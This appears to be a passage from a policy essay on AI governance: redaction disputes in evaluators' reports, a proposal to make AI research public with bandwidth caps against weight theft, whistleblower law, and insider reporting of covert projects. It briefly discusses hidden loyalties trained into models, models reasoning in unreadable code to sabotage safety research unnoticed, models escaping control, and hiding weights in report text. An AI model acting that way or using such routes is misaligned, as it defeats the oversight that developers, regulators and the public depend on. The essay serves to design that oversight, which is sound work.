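It would be better for a neutral arbiter, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, to settle disputes over what evaluators may publish. The parties would choose the arbiter when they sign the contract. The arbiter would ask whether a disputed passage would help a rival or an attacker, and whether leaving it out would change what a careful reader believes. Anthropic's admission that it might have exceeded a factor of two should be published under this test, because it would have changed readers' beliefs and helped rivals very little.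 The details of a training method should usually stay out. If the answer to both questions is yes, each side could propose its own wording and the arbiter would have to pick one. An extreme proposal would probably lose, so both sides would have a reason to be moderate.

Arbitration would reveal the company's secrets to one or two more people, and it is hard to find arbitrators who understand frontier research but have no ties to a developer. It would also delay the report, so the evaluator should be free to publish everything that isn't in dispute. The biggest obstacle is that a company has little reason to give up the final say over publication voluntarily. A law will probably have to require arbitration, perhaps the same law that makes embedded evaluators compulsory.

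Another term would give a regulator the full version of the report. Officials could then act on evidence that the public can't see, and a company would gain much less by hiding bad news. But the regulator might leak the report or use it for political ends, which is a serious worry in the United States while officials at the federal testing center answer informally to the White House. Companies might also be less open with evaluators if they knew officials would read everything. One compromise is to let a few named officials read the report at the company's offices without keeping a copy. They could take notes only on matters that might require action.

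If no regulator is trustworthy enough, the evaluator can still preserve the evidence. When it publishes the redacted report, it also publishes a hash of the full version and leaves that version with a custodian. An auditor can later use the hash to check whether the file has changed. After about two years, when many of the research secrets are out of date, the custodian releases the full version, except for any details that would still help an attacker. The company would know from the start that readers will eventually see most of what it removed and can judge whether the redactions were fair. The evaluator should add a long random string to the document before hashing it. Otherwise, if the only redaction were a single number, anyone could try every plausible value until the hash matched.

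## How much AI research to open to the public

If a custodian releases an evaluator's full report after two years, readers can judge old redactions but still can't check today's claims. A more radical solution is to publish the research itself as it happens, which would leave little to redact. *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, proposes this as part of an agreement between the United States and China. The two governments delay superintelligence (AI smarter than people in every way) until 2040, and each can destroy the other's AI chips if the agreement fails. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call their scenario a recommendation, not a prediction.

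### Four options

The scenario's transparency plan compares four arrangements, all of which keep model weights secure and let both governments check how chips are used without having to trust each other.

| Option | What leaves the research site | Who sees the research | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Code, methods and records of experiments; weights go only to secured sites that serve users | Everyone | Most secrecy about methods, and the commercial lead that came with it |
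| Filtered transparency | Reports approved by both sides; weights for serving users; staff, who come and go | Researchers and auditors inside, while the public reads the reports | Open debate about whether the models are safe |
| Algorithmic security | Weights for serving users, and almost nothing else | Researchers and auditors who stay on site | Any real check from outside, and the staff's freedom to leave |
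| Halt to large-scale research | Nothing, because there is no such research | Nobody; inspectors only count and check chips | New models and whatever good they would have done |

Filtered transparency can range from publishing nearly everything to nearly sealing the site, depending on how much the two sides redact. The reports are also a security risk, since someone could hide pieces of a model's weights in their wording or figures.

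AI companies would find it hard to keep their research methods secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND that drew on 20 experts, identifies 44 ways that methods can leak, many of which involve people rather than computers. The attention mechanism behind modern language models, for example, is simple enough that someone could have leaked it in a conversation at a party. To keep methods from the most capable states, a company would need isolated networks, vetted staff, travel limits and possibly living quarters on site, and some of these measures take years to put in place.

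At that level, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive areas. This is good for secrecy but bad for auditing, because an auditor can't judge whether a whole project is safe after seeing only one part of it. Giving an auditor access to every part, however, makes that person the best target for a spy.

Halting AI research avoids the problem of leaks, since nobody is discovering new methods. This option resembles MIRI's proposals, and governments could enforce it without reading any company's files. The AI Futures Project treats a halt as part of a different plan, because its preferred plan allows new models. It thinks the choice among the other three options depends mainly on whether covert projects or bad regulation is the greater danger. It fears bad regulation more, so it recommends making nearly everything public.

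### How public research would work

Under total research transparency, companies would do their research on guarded campuses, with each company in its own data center. American and Chinese auditors would use monitoring devices to make sure every company kept full logs. Separate inference data centers would run finished models for customers. They would accept any request but run only approved models and release only verified replies.

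The research sites would keep three databases:

- The opaque database holds weights, models' internal activity, some training data and some training settings. Nobody can read it directly, including the company's own researchers.
- The transparent internal database holds everything else, such as code, prompts and models' written reasoning. People outside the site can't browse it, but they can request things from it.
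- The public database records everything that enters or leaves the site, including what researchers do there and what outsiders ask for.

Anything an outsider requests from the internal database is copied to the public one, where everyone can read it for free. Outsiders could also rent computing power on the site and experiment on unfinished models, on the same terms as the company's staff. Someone without the skill to do this could pay for an AI to search the internal records and write a short report.

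All outgoing information would share a limit of about 1 megabyte a second, and an auction would decide who gets to use it. The limit is there to protect the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so sending it out would take

2 x 10^12 bytes / 10^6 bytes per second = 2 x 10^6 seconds, or about 23 days

| Share of the channel a thief can use | 2-terabyte model | Same model compressed to half a terabyte | 10 megabytes of code |
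|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23 days | 6 days | 10 seconds |
| 10% | 231 days | 58 days | 100 seconds |
| 1% | 6.3 years | 1.6 years | 17 minutes |

The cap on outgoing data is weak on its own, because someone who could fill the channel unnoticed would have the model in just over three weeks. It works only if inspection keeps hidden traffic to about 1% of the channel's capacity. Theft would then take about six years, and most models would be out of date by the time it was complete. Making copies of the outgoing data public helps, because anyone can look for suspicious patterns in them. But ten sites that held the same model and cheated together could cut the six years to under eight months.

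The cap, like a slow cable on a sealed cluster, protects weights but not methods. It also can't stop a short, dangerous answer. If someone rented an unfinished model and got it to write instructions for making a pathogen, a 10-kilobyte reply would leave in a hundredth of a second and go straight into the public database. The plan lets the sites hold back a small amount of sensitive information, but whoever decides what counts as sensitive would have much the same power as a company that redacts an evaluator's report.

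### What a covert project would gain

The plan estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects under total transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. The estimates depend on how much progress comes from easily shared ideas, such as a better model architecture, and how much from large datasets, which are harder to move. The plan calls the figures very rough and says its writers aren't security experts.

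The gap between the first two figures is surprisingly small. Companies that chose filtered reports would give up most public scrutiny and still lose nearly half of their secrets, mainly because researchers talk outside work. The 14% may be optimistic for the first few years, before the sealed sites are finished.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a leaked method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips, when the world has about 200 million and uses half of them for AI research. The covert project would therefore have about 1/200 of the open projects' research computing.

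Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that helps show what this means:

speed of progress is proportional to (labor)^0.55 x (research computing)^0.45

If the covert project had as much research labor as the open ones, it would progress at (1/200)^0.45, or about 9%, of their speed. AI now does much of this labor and runs on the same scarce chips, so the real figure would probably be lower. A covert project would therefore depend heavily on leaks. In an interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo's team held that a project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. That is plausible, but a slower project might still be dangerous if it built just one model that could design weapons or improve itself.

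The next table shows how much more a covert project could get from the same chips after three years, using leaked methods alone. It assumes that a project receiving 67% of progress improves at 67% of the open projects' exponential rate. The threefold yearly gain is the estimate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite for language models up to 2023. The tenfold gain is invented to show what happens if AI speeds up research a lot.

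| Share of progress received | Methods improve 3 times a year | Methods improve 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the open projects) | 27 times | 1,000 times |
| 67% | 9.1 times | 102 times |
| 47% | 4.7 times | 26 times |
| 14% | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |

Sealing the research instead of publishing it would make the covert project about 6 times weaker at the slower rate and about 39 times weaker at the faster rate. For comparison, the project would have 20 times fewer chips if better inspections meant it could hide only 0.25% of the world's chips instead of 5%. So finding hidden chips matters more than keeping methods secret if methods improve slowly, but less if they improve fast.

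### If methods matter more than chips

The faster rate may be closer to the truth. Kaplan wrote on December 4 that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in models' capabilities. If so, a leak is worth more than it would be if the field advanced mainly by buying chips, and the case for total transparency is weaker than it seemed in July.

The plan partly addresses this by preventing most new secrets from arising. Governments would limit algorithmic progress and let models improve mainly through more computing, which can't leak. Kaplan's statement suggests that this would reverse how the field has been advancing. An agreement would have to restrict research as well as the size of training runs, and companies would resist the limits on research more.

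Limits on research computing might help reduce leaks, since fewer experiments would mean fewer discoveries to leak. Kaplan also called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need chips to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli favors rules that restrict the computing used for research.

How much a leak would help a small covert project also depends on the kind of discovery. Some methods work well only in very large training runs, and others depend on huge collections of training tasks or on software written for particular chips. These would help such a project much less than an idea that can be explained on one page. It's unclear from Kaplan's statement how much recent progress was of each kind, so nobody can yet use it to re-estimate the damage from leaks.

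The same statement also strengthens part of the case for openness. If methods drive progress, a regulator who only counts chips will miss much of it. Someone outside the companies has to see the methods, though not necessarily the whole public.

### Would public scrutiny improve regulation?

The main argument for total transparency is that it would lead to better rules. It has four premises.

Regulators will have to make decisions that need current technical evidence, such as whether to ban a new training method. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of losing control of AI is so immature that it is too early to talk about auditing companies. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute.

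Another is that company insiders can't be relied on to interpret the evidence, because they have a financial interest in the answer. Rival companies would be happy to report each other's recklessness, but they might all oppose rules that apply to the whole industry. Ajeya Cotra, who ran METR's risk assessment of four developers this spring, describes a related problem in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026). METR had to show in advance how each of its questions related to misalignment. It couldn't make open-ended requests, such as asking a company to describe its training process in detail, so it had little chance of finding problems it hadn't thought of. For months only a few METR staff could discuss the answers. Once they could talk to more people, they heard many new considerations.

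This is good evidence for wider access. But the people who helped were informed peers, so it supports giving access to several hundred independent researchers about as well as it supports giving access to everyone.

The argument also assumes that the public would read the logs. At 1 megabyte a second, a site could release 86 gigabytes a day, or about 14 billion words. About 120,000 people would each have to read for eight hours a day to keep up. Even that much text might be a small part of the internal records. If the site's AI agents wrote 10 million tokens a second, or about 40 megabytes of text, only a fortieth of it could leave the site.

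AI would therefore have to do most of the reading, and this could work well. If each independent analysis has a 2% chance of noticing a particular violation, ten government auditors would have about an 18% chance of catching it, while 200 outside groups would have about 98%. A cheater would also find it harder to predict what 200 groups will look for. But if the groups all used the same AI model to search, they might all miss the same violation, and 200 analyses would be little more likely to catch it than one.

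Experience with open software is mixed. Hall, Mundahl and Park, in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, describe how security researchers have for decades rejected the idea that hiding a system's design protects it from attack. But publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it carefully. The Heartbleed flaw, in open software that protected much of the web, went unreported for about two years, until 2014. AI training methods also differ from the designs that security researchers want published. A lock's design can be public because the key stays secret, and this plan keeps the weights secret in the same way. But a training method is valuable in itself, so publishing it gives that value away.

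Tadepalli's essay is an encouraging example of public scrutiny. METR had estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. About three weeks later, Tadepalli used the public report to argue that the share was below half, because Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to add research computing as its researchers became more productive. If this is right, it changes which rules make sense. Readers can't tell which estimate is right because Anthropic keeps its computing figures secret, but they probably could under total transparency.

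The remaining premise is that governments would act on what the public finds. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critical reply that otherwise welcomes open AI research, calls this half a deal. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how to make models that keep learning after release. Outsiders notice quickly, American and Chinese regulators disagree about whether this is safe, and the two presidents argue and threaten each other until they agree on a ban. The plan has no procedure for settling such disputes, and the critic doubts that states would sign an agreement whose only formal remedy is to destroy each other's chips.

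A member of the plan's team replied that they had debated how much structure to add, would welcome a better design, and thought transparency would still be an improvement without one. That may be true, but the lack of a procedure for handling disputes makes the plan less stable, because transparency will uncover more disputes and each one could lead somebody to leave. A drafter should at least add a temporary rule, such as suspending a disputed method for 60 days while a joint panel studies it.

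### Would it weaken the race?

Companies now have a strong reason to look for better methods, because a secret method gives them an advantage over rivals. If everyone could see every method immediately, that advantage would disappear, and companies would have much less reason to look. The plan gives the example of AI that reasons in internal codes instead of readable text. Many researchers want to avoid this because it would make models harder to monitor, but each company fears that a rival will do it first. If research were public, each company could see that nobody else was trying it.

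This is the most original part of the argument, and it seems at least partly right. But some valuable training data and settings stay hidden in the opaque database, so companies might compete over those. An inventor would also keep a head start while others learned to understand and apply the method. And a company that expects its discoveries to help everyone else has less reason to invest in any research, including research on safer methods. An agreement to slow down is partly meant to reduce investment in general research, but governments might have to pay for the safety work.

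Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who studies risks from AI, took a less favorable view of open research in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and thought that more openness would have mostly good effects in the short term. Openness about safety techniques and goals also looked good in the long term. But openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make the race to develop advanced AI closer just as the technology arrives, leaving the leading developer less time to work on safety.

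A developer with a six-month lead can spend up to six months on safety and still finish first. If published research cuts that lead to one month, it can spend only one month. The AI Futures Project would answer that under an enforced agreement, the time for safety depends on the agreed limits rather than on anyone's lead, so all developers could take six months, or six years.

Both arguments are sound under their own assumptions, so the order of events matters. If governments open the research before limits on training are working, they get Bostrom's tight race. If they open it afterwards, they may make the agreement more stable by weakening the motive to cheat, since no company has a secret lead to exploit. But if the agreement later collapses, total transparency could make the failure more dangerous, because all the developers will be nearly level and none will have time to spare.

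### Would it expose hidden loyalties?

A hidden loyalty is an aim that somebody secretly trains into a model, such as favoring the company's owner or a political party in a crisis. Armies and governments may soon depend on these models, so even a small chance of a hidden loyalty is serious. According to the plan, public research would almost eliminate the danger, because every step of training would leave a record that others could follow.

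This reasoning rests on the assumptions that training a loyalty into a model leaves a trace, that the trace is where people can find it, and that somebody recognizes it. The first assumption is reasonable, since a model's aims must come from its training. The second is doubtful, because the opaque database contains some of the training data, which is an obvious place to hide a loyalty. In the auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025, the successful teams relied heavily on training data. If the public can't see all of it, the sites should at least let outsiders run searches over the hidden part and receive the results.

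The trace could also be hard to recognize, because a thousand innocent-looking examples might together teach a model to favor someone. If the AI that searches the records was trained by the same people, it might have the same loyalty and report nothing, so outsiders should be able to search with their own models. I don't think public research would eliminate the danger, even with these changes, but it would make a hidden loyalty much riskier to plant, especially for a government that could otherwise pressure its own auditors.

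### Other objections

If every result is public, a company may avoid research that could make it look bad, such as tests of how its models misbehave. The plan acknowledges this drawback but would reduce it by letting anyone rent computing power on the site and run the tests that the company avoided. The pressure to avoid such research would be stronger if the company had to publish its results but nobody else could run tests. A law that requires developers to publish every safety test should therefore also specify which tests they must run.

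Privacy is another concern. The critical reply objects that the wider plan would let governments monitor nearly all use of AI. The plan would limit services that firmly guarantee nobody keeps users' data to computing equal to 100,000 H100 chips worldwide, while up to 100 billion could run without that guarantee. The team answered that the plan would still work reasonably well with much more private use. Privacy also matters at research sites, because guards would carry records of high-risk uses there for safety researchers to study. Those records should stay in the opaque database, because otherwise a single request could get a user's conversations published.

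The biggest obstacle to opening AI research is that the most powerful parties would lose the most. Cotra, who likes the idea, says it would essentially wipe out the intellectual property of the world's most powerful companies and make the United States give up much of its lead over China. Cotra expects a more limited system built on outside auditors, which is METR's own line of work. *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) also considers a sweeping US-China agreement to slow AI unlikely, though the two countries may cooperate on the most dangerous risks. In November, Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence because that evidence could help other developers, so the company is very unlikely to agree to publish its code.

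Companies and countries that are behind in AI have more to gain from open research. Plan A expects dozens of companies to catch up, and their governments might support the plan for that reason. But China may not think it is behind, as the critical reply points out, and it would then have less reason to accept such an invasive arrangement. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the scenario as one in which America makes only good choices. The plan is meant partly as a minimum standard for judging other proposals, and it works better as that than as a forecast of what governments will accept.

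Going first is also risky, because a country can't take back research it has published. If the United States opened all of its research on one day and China then delayed, China would have the American research without having shared its own. The two sides could instead exchange research in 12 monthly batches, each releasing its next batch only after checking the other's last one. A country that cheated would then gain only about one batch.

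### What could be opened sooner

Companies have started to publish some summary figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's record. Pachocki suggested that each developer set limits based partly on loss, and not cross them until it can understand and monitor its models well enough.

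These figures show trends and very little about methods, so publishing them carries little risk. But the companies calculate them, and outsiders can't check them without the underlying records. Loss also leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve problems. A company could make a model much more capable during that stage without changing its loss.

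A drafter who can't get total transparency could use Bostrom's distinctions to decide what to open first. *Beyond the binary*, from the think tank CFG, recommends something similar for weights, with developers opening models in stages as they demonstrate that it is safe. Nobody can recall weights or methods after release, so the same caution makes sense for methods.

| Information | When to publish | Main risk |
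|---|---|---|
| Safety techniques and test results | At once, without details that help attackers | Companies avoid embarrassing tests |
| The aims a model is trained to have | At once | The published aims may not be the real ones |
| Computing use and AI's share of research | Every few weeks | Rivals learn how fast the company is moving |
| Origin of training data, and who changed it | To evaluators at once; to the public after a privacy check | Rivals copy the sources |
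| Training methods | After a delay, once limits on training are working | Covert projects use them |
| Weights of frontier models | Not while they are dangerous | Anyone can remove the safeguards |

The delay in publishing training methods should depend on how long they stay valuable as secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. If methods improve threefold each year, a covert project using a year-old archive would need about three times as much computing as the open projects to get the same result. The same archive would still help someone looking for a hidden loyalty in a model that governments continue to use, but it would be much less useful to a regulator deciding this month whether a training run is safe to continue. Evaluators would therefore still need to see current methods.

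## What staff may tell people outside the company

Evaluators can study a company's current methods only in the projects they know about. A company can hide a project by leaving it out of the list and files it gives them, but some of its staff will know about it. Formal access therefore needs a second channel, outside the company's control, through which staff can report a danger or a violation without asking permission. A whistleblower is someone who makes such a report.

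Without that channel, companies can use contracts to keep their staff quiet. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2040*, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full in *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. The signatories asked companies to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise.

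### What the laws cover

A drafter has to decide who gets protection, what they may report, who may receive the report, and what happens if the employer retaliates. The table compares the main laws and the leading federal bill.

| | California | European Union | US federal law now | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees | Employees, contractors, job applicants, and relatives who might suffer | Mainly staff of listed companies | Employees and contractors, current and former |
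| Reporting what | Any violation of law; for some safety staff, also catastrophic risks | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Securities fraud and related violations | Violations of federal law; failure to respond to a serious danger; security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI |
| To whom | Managers, the attorney general, federal authorities; other agencies for violations | The company or the authorities; the public in some cases | Managers, federal agencies, Congress | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
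| Remedy | Damages, court orders, a fine of up to $10,000 | Varies by country, but the employer must justify its action | Reinstatement and back pay | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

California's protections come from SB 53 and an older labor law that covers every industry. SB 53's rule on proof, reproduced on FindLaw, favors workers. An employee must show that a protected report was probably a contributing factor in the employer's action. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing anyway. A judge can also order temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and must consider whether the case would deter other staff from using these protections.

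Proof matters because employers can nearly always give another reason for firing someone. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, weeks after the executive objected to a risky product launch. OpenAI said the firing was for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which the executive denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and neither can colleagues deciding whether to speak up.

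The $10,000 fine is far too small. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, notes that other violations of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million each, though a worker who sues for retaliation can also win damages.

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and must show the reports each quarter to its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. But LawAI notes that the law doesn't forbid a company from trying to identify the person. If only 20 people knew about a problem, the company may be able to do so quickly.

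Federal protection for AI whistleblowers is patchy. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may cover staff of listed companies who report securities fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill, would go much further by preventing workers from signing away their rights under it or being forced into arbitration first. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, also has a section on retaliation. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress that month, and neither text appears to have become law since.

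*AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, would amend the Senate bill to explicitly ban confidentiality agreements that discourage reports and to allow court orders that take effect before a case ends. Under the current text, a worker may have to wait 180 days for the Labor Department before suing. The amendments would also protect people who go public when other channels have failed or the danger is serious and imminent. The EU's whistleblower directive already does this, but California's law doesn't explicitly.

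### A danger that breaks no law

Suppose a developer trains a model to reason in a code nobody can read, and a worker in San Francisco thinks this will let the model sabotage safety research unnoticed. No law forbids the method, and whether the worker can safely report it depends mostly on their job.

Under SB 53, only a "covered employee" gets protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. The term covers people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher probably qualifies. LawAI thinks courts could read the definition broadly enough to include security staff, or narrowly enough to exclude much of the safety team. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed who could qualify. Contractors who test models get no protection, although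 developers often use them for this work.

To be protected under SB 53, the researcher must also have reasonable cause to believe that a single incident could cause more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a model committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. A worker who expects 49 deaths has no clear protection under this rule. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers a significant danger to even one person and protects contractors.

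SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If a company had promised in its framework to keep its models' reasoning readable, adopting a method that made the reasoning unreadable would violate the law, and any employee could report it with protection. But this requirement, like the FTC's powers, gives companies a reason to promise less.

The gap is probably narrower in the EU. The AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a danger may itself be a breach. But European employment protections are of little use to staff in San Francisco, where many of the people who know about frontier models work.

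The Senate bill handles the example best because it covers any failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, and it protects the contractor as well as the researcher. A drafter could copy that wording. But the report still has to reach someone who can act on it, and LawAI warns that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company hasn't broken the law.

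### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact there.

OpenAI says all three researchers broke its rules on information. On October 1, it said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). It later said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said that each had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's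 *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). An internal memo expressed strong agreement with the researchers' safety recommendations and denied that OpenAI fires people for raising concerns.

The researchers dispute this, and each gave a different account of the reason they heard:

- Korbak said that OpenAI objected to the way Korbak had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote.
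- Balesni was told of speaking too much to outside safety organizations, took this to imply a leak, and denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.
- Wang said the stated reason was accessing an executive's email. By Wang's account, OpenAI had granted that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never completed a request to remove it.

In a joint letter of October 8, they also denied leaking concerns to *The Information*, a news site, about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. They warned that such abrupt dismissals "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). They feared that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR or give auditors much less access.

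OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, so the first of those fears didn't come true. The rest is hard to judge because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, METR declined to comment, and a company can't show outsiders exactly which secrets someone mishandled without revealing them. Even if the three broke reasonable rules, staff who don't know what those rules were can't tell how to avoid being dismissed themselves, so the dismissals could discourage them from talking to evaluators.

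Whistleblower law might not have helped Korbak, because SB 53 protects reports to managers and certain officials but not to outside evaluators such as METR. The Senate bill has the same gap. The simplest fix would be to add evaluators working under an access agreement to the list of people who may receive a protected report.

The case also shows the danger of a contract that lets staff speak to evaluators without defining what they may say. The company can decide afterwards what was allowed, and the employee bears the whole risk. A careful employee will then say as little as possible, which makes the evaluator's conclusions less credible. A better contract would let staff share anything they see in their normal work that is relevant to the assessment, except for listed items such as model weights, passwords and customers' data. An employee who was unsure could ask a named lawyer at the company,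 and could share the information if the lawyer didn't answer within two working days.

The company would still need to be able to dismiss someone who broke those rules. But it should have to give written reasons, and a neutral arbiter who can read the confidential evidence should review them. OpenAI would lose some control under this arrangement, but it would have had a way to prove its case in October without publishing secrets.

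### How likely is it that somebody reports?

Insiders could also reveal a covert project that chip counts and satellites had missed. If each of n people has an independent chance p of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report is

1 - (1 - p)^n

With 500 people and a 0.1% chance each, this is 1 - 0.999^500, or about 39%.

| People who know | 0.01% chance each | 0.1% chance each | 1% chance each |
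|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 500 | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 2,000 | 18% | 86% | over 99.9% |

These chances are invented, since nobody has measured them for AI projects. Still, insiders could plausibly make a difference. In the earlier example, a 25% chance of detection was enough to deter cheating. If each person had a 0.1% chance of reporting in a given year, a project with 288 people would reach that level over the year. But over the 29 days in which the site described earlier could complete a run of 10^26 operations, even 500 people would have only about a 4% chance of producing a report.

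Assuming that people decide independently also overstates the chance of a report. People on a secret project may all believe in it, perhaps because managers chose them for that. Suppose there is a 90% chance that nobody in the group would ever report, and a 10% chance that each person independently has a 1% chance of reporting. Each person's overall chance of reporting is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one report from 500 people falls from 39% to about 10%. It stays at about 10% even with 5,000 people, a number that would make a report almost certain if they decided independently.

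Fear has a similar effect because it affects all staff at once. If one well-known dismissal halved each person's chance of reporting, the chance that at least one of 500 people reports would drop from 39% to 22%. In an authoritarian state, the penalty could be prison or worse. The state running the project won't protect whoever exposes it, so other parties to an agreement would have to offer asylum and money, and get the person's family out.

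Automation may be the biggest problem. If AI agents did 90% of the work of those 500 people, 50 people would remain, and the chance of a report would be 5%. The managers could also keep the most loyal ones. Secrecy within the project also reduces the number of people who could report it, because only those who understand that it breaks the agreement can do so. Insider reports are therefore likely to become less useful just as AI makes small covert projects more dangerous.

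### Spies, rivals and grudges

Companies reasonably worry that a protected channel would help spies, because a suspected spy could file a safety report and then call any dismissal retaliation. California's law partly addresses this, since even a temporary court order can't stop a company from disciplining a worker for conduct unrelated to the report. A spy also has little need for a legal channel, where officials will ask questions. The greater risk is probably that spies will target the office that receives the reports. Because it would hold reports from every frontier developer, it should store as little technical detail as it can.

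Rivals could benefit if workers made a training method public. This is a good reason to make workers try a confidential channel first in most cases, and to protect only as much disclosure as is needed to show the danger. But it doesn't justify forbidding confidential reports to officials, because researchers already take valuable methods with them when they change employers, and a few reports add little risk by comparison.

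False reports are harder to deal with, particularly between states. A rival could bribe someone inside an honest project to invent a violation. If each of 500 people had a 0.01% chance of making a false report in a given year, there would be about a 5% chance of at least one that year. At 0.02%, the chance would be nearly 10%. In the earlier example, that was enough to destroy the deal if an accusation led straight to punishment. A report should therefore trigger a check before any penalty. Inspectors could start with records they already hold and ask for more access only if those records supported the claim.

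The law should protect people who had reasonable cause to believe what they reported, whatever their motive, but not those who knowingly lied. Some people who report will have grudges, and a few will be hoping to save their jobs. A resentful employee may still be telling the truth, and contented colleagues have less reason to take the risk of reporting.

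## How access arrangements have broken down

An insider's report is of little use if the accused state can shut inspectors out before they check it. States have done this several times in arms control, and some have left agreements altogether. Four of these cases suggest where an AI agreement is likely to fail and how much warning its members would get.

### New START

New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* reports that each side got 18 short-notice inspections a year, a database of the other's missiles, bombers and bases, notices when missiles or bombers moved, and data from up to five missile tests. Inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads. Satellites supplied much of the other information each side had.

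The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never restarted them. In August 2022 Russia refused an American inspection. It then called off a November meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two sides handled complaints. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia at first said the meeting was only "postponed". In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sending data, though it promised to stay within the treaty's limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, Russia would resume only if Washington stopped supporting Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks, conditions that did not concern how the inspections worked.

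The United States responded by withholding its own data, notices and missile-test recordings and revoking Russian inspectors' visas, according to the US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). It warned Russia in advance and offered to reverse these steps if Russia returned to compliance, but Russia didn't. The United States still sent notices of missile launches because a separate 1988 agreement covered them.

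Satellites could provide only some of the information inspectors had gathered. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the US State Department expressed high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024, but said Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number." Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, had reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The department conceded that inspections wouldn't have removed all doubt.

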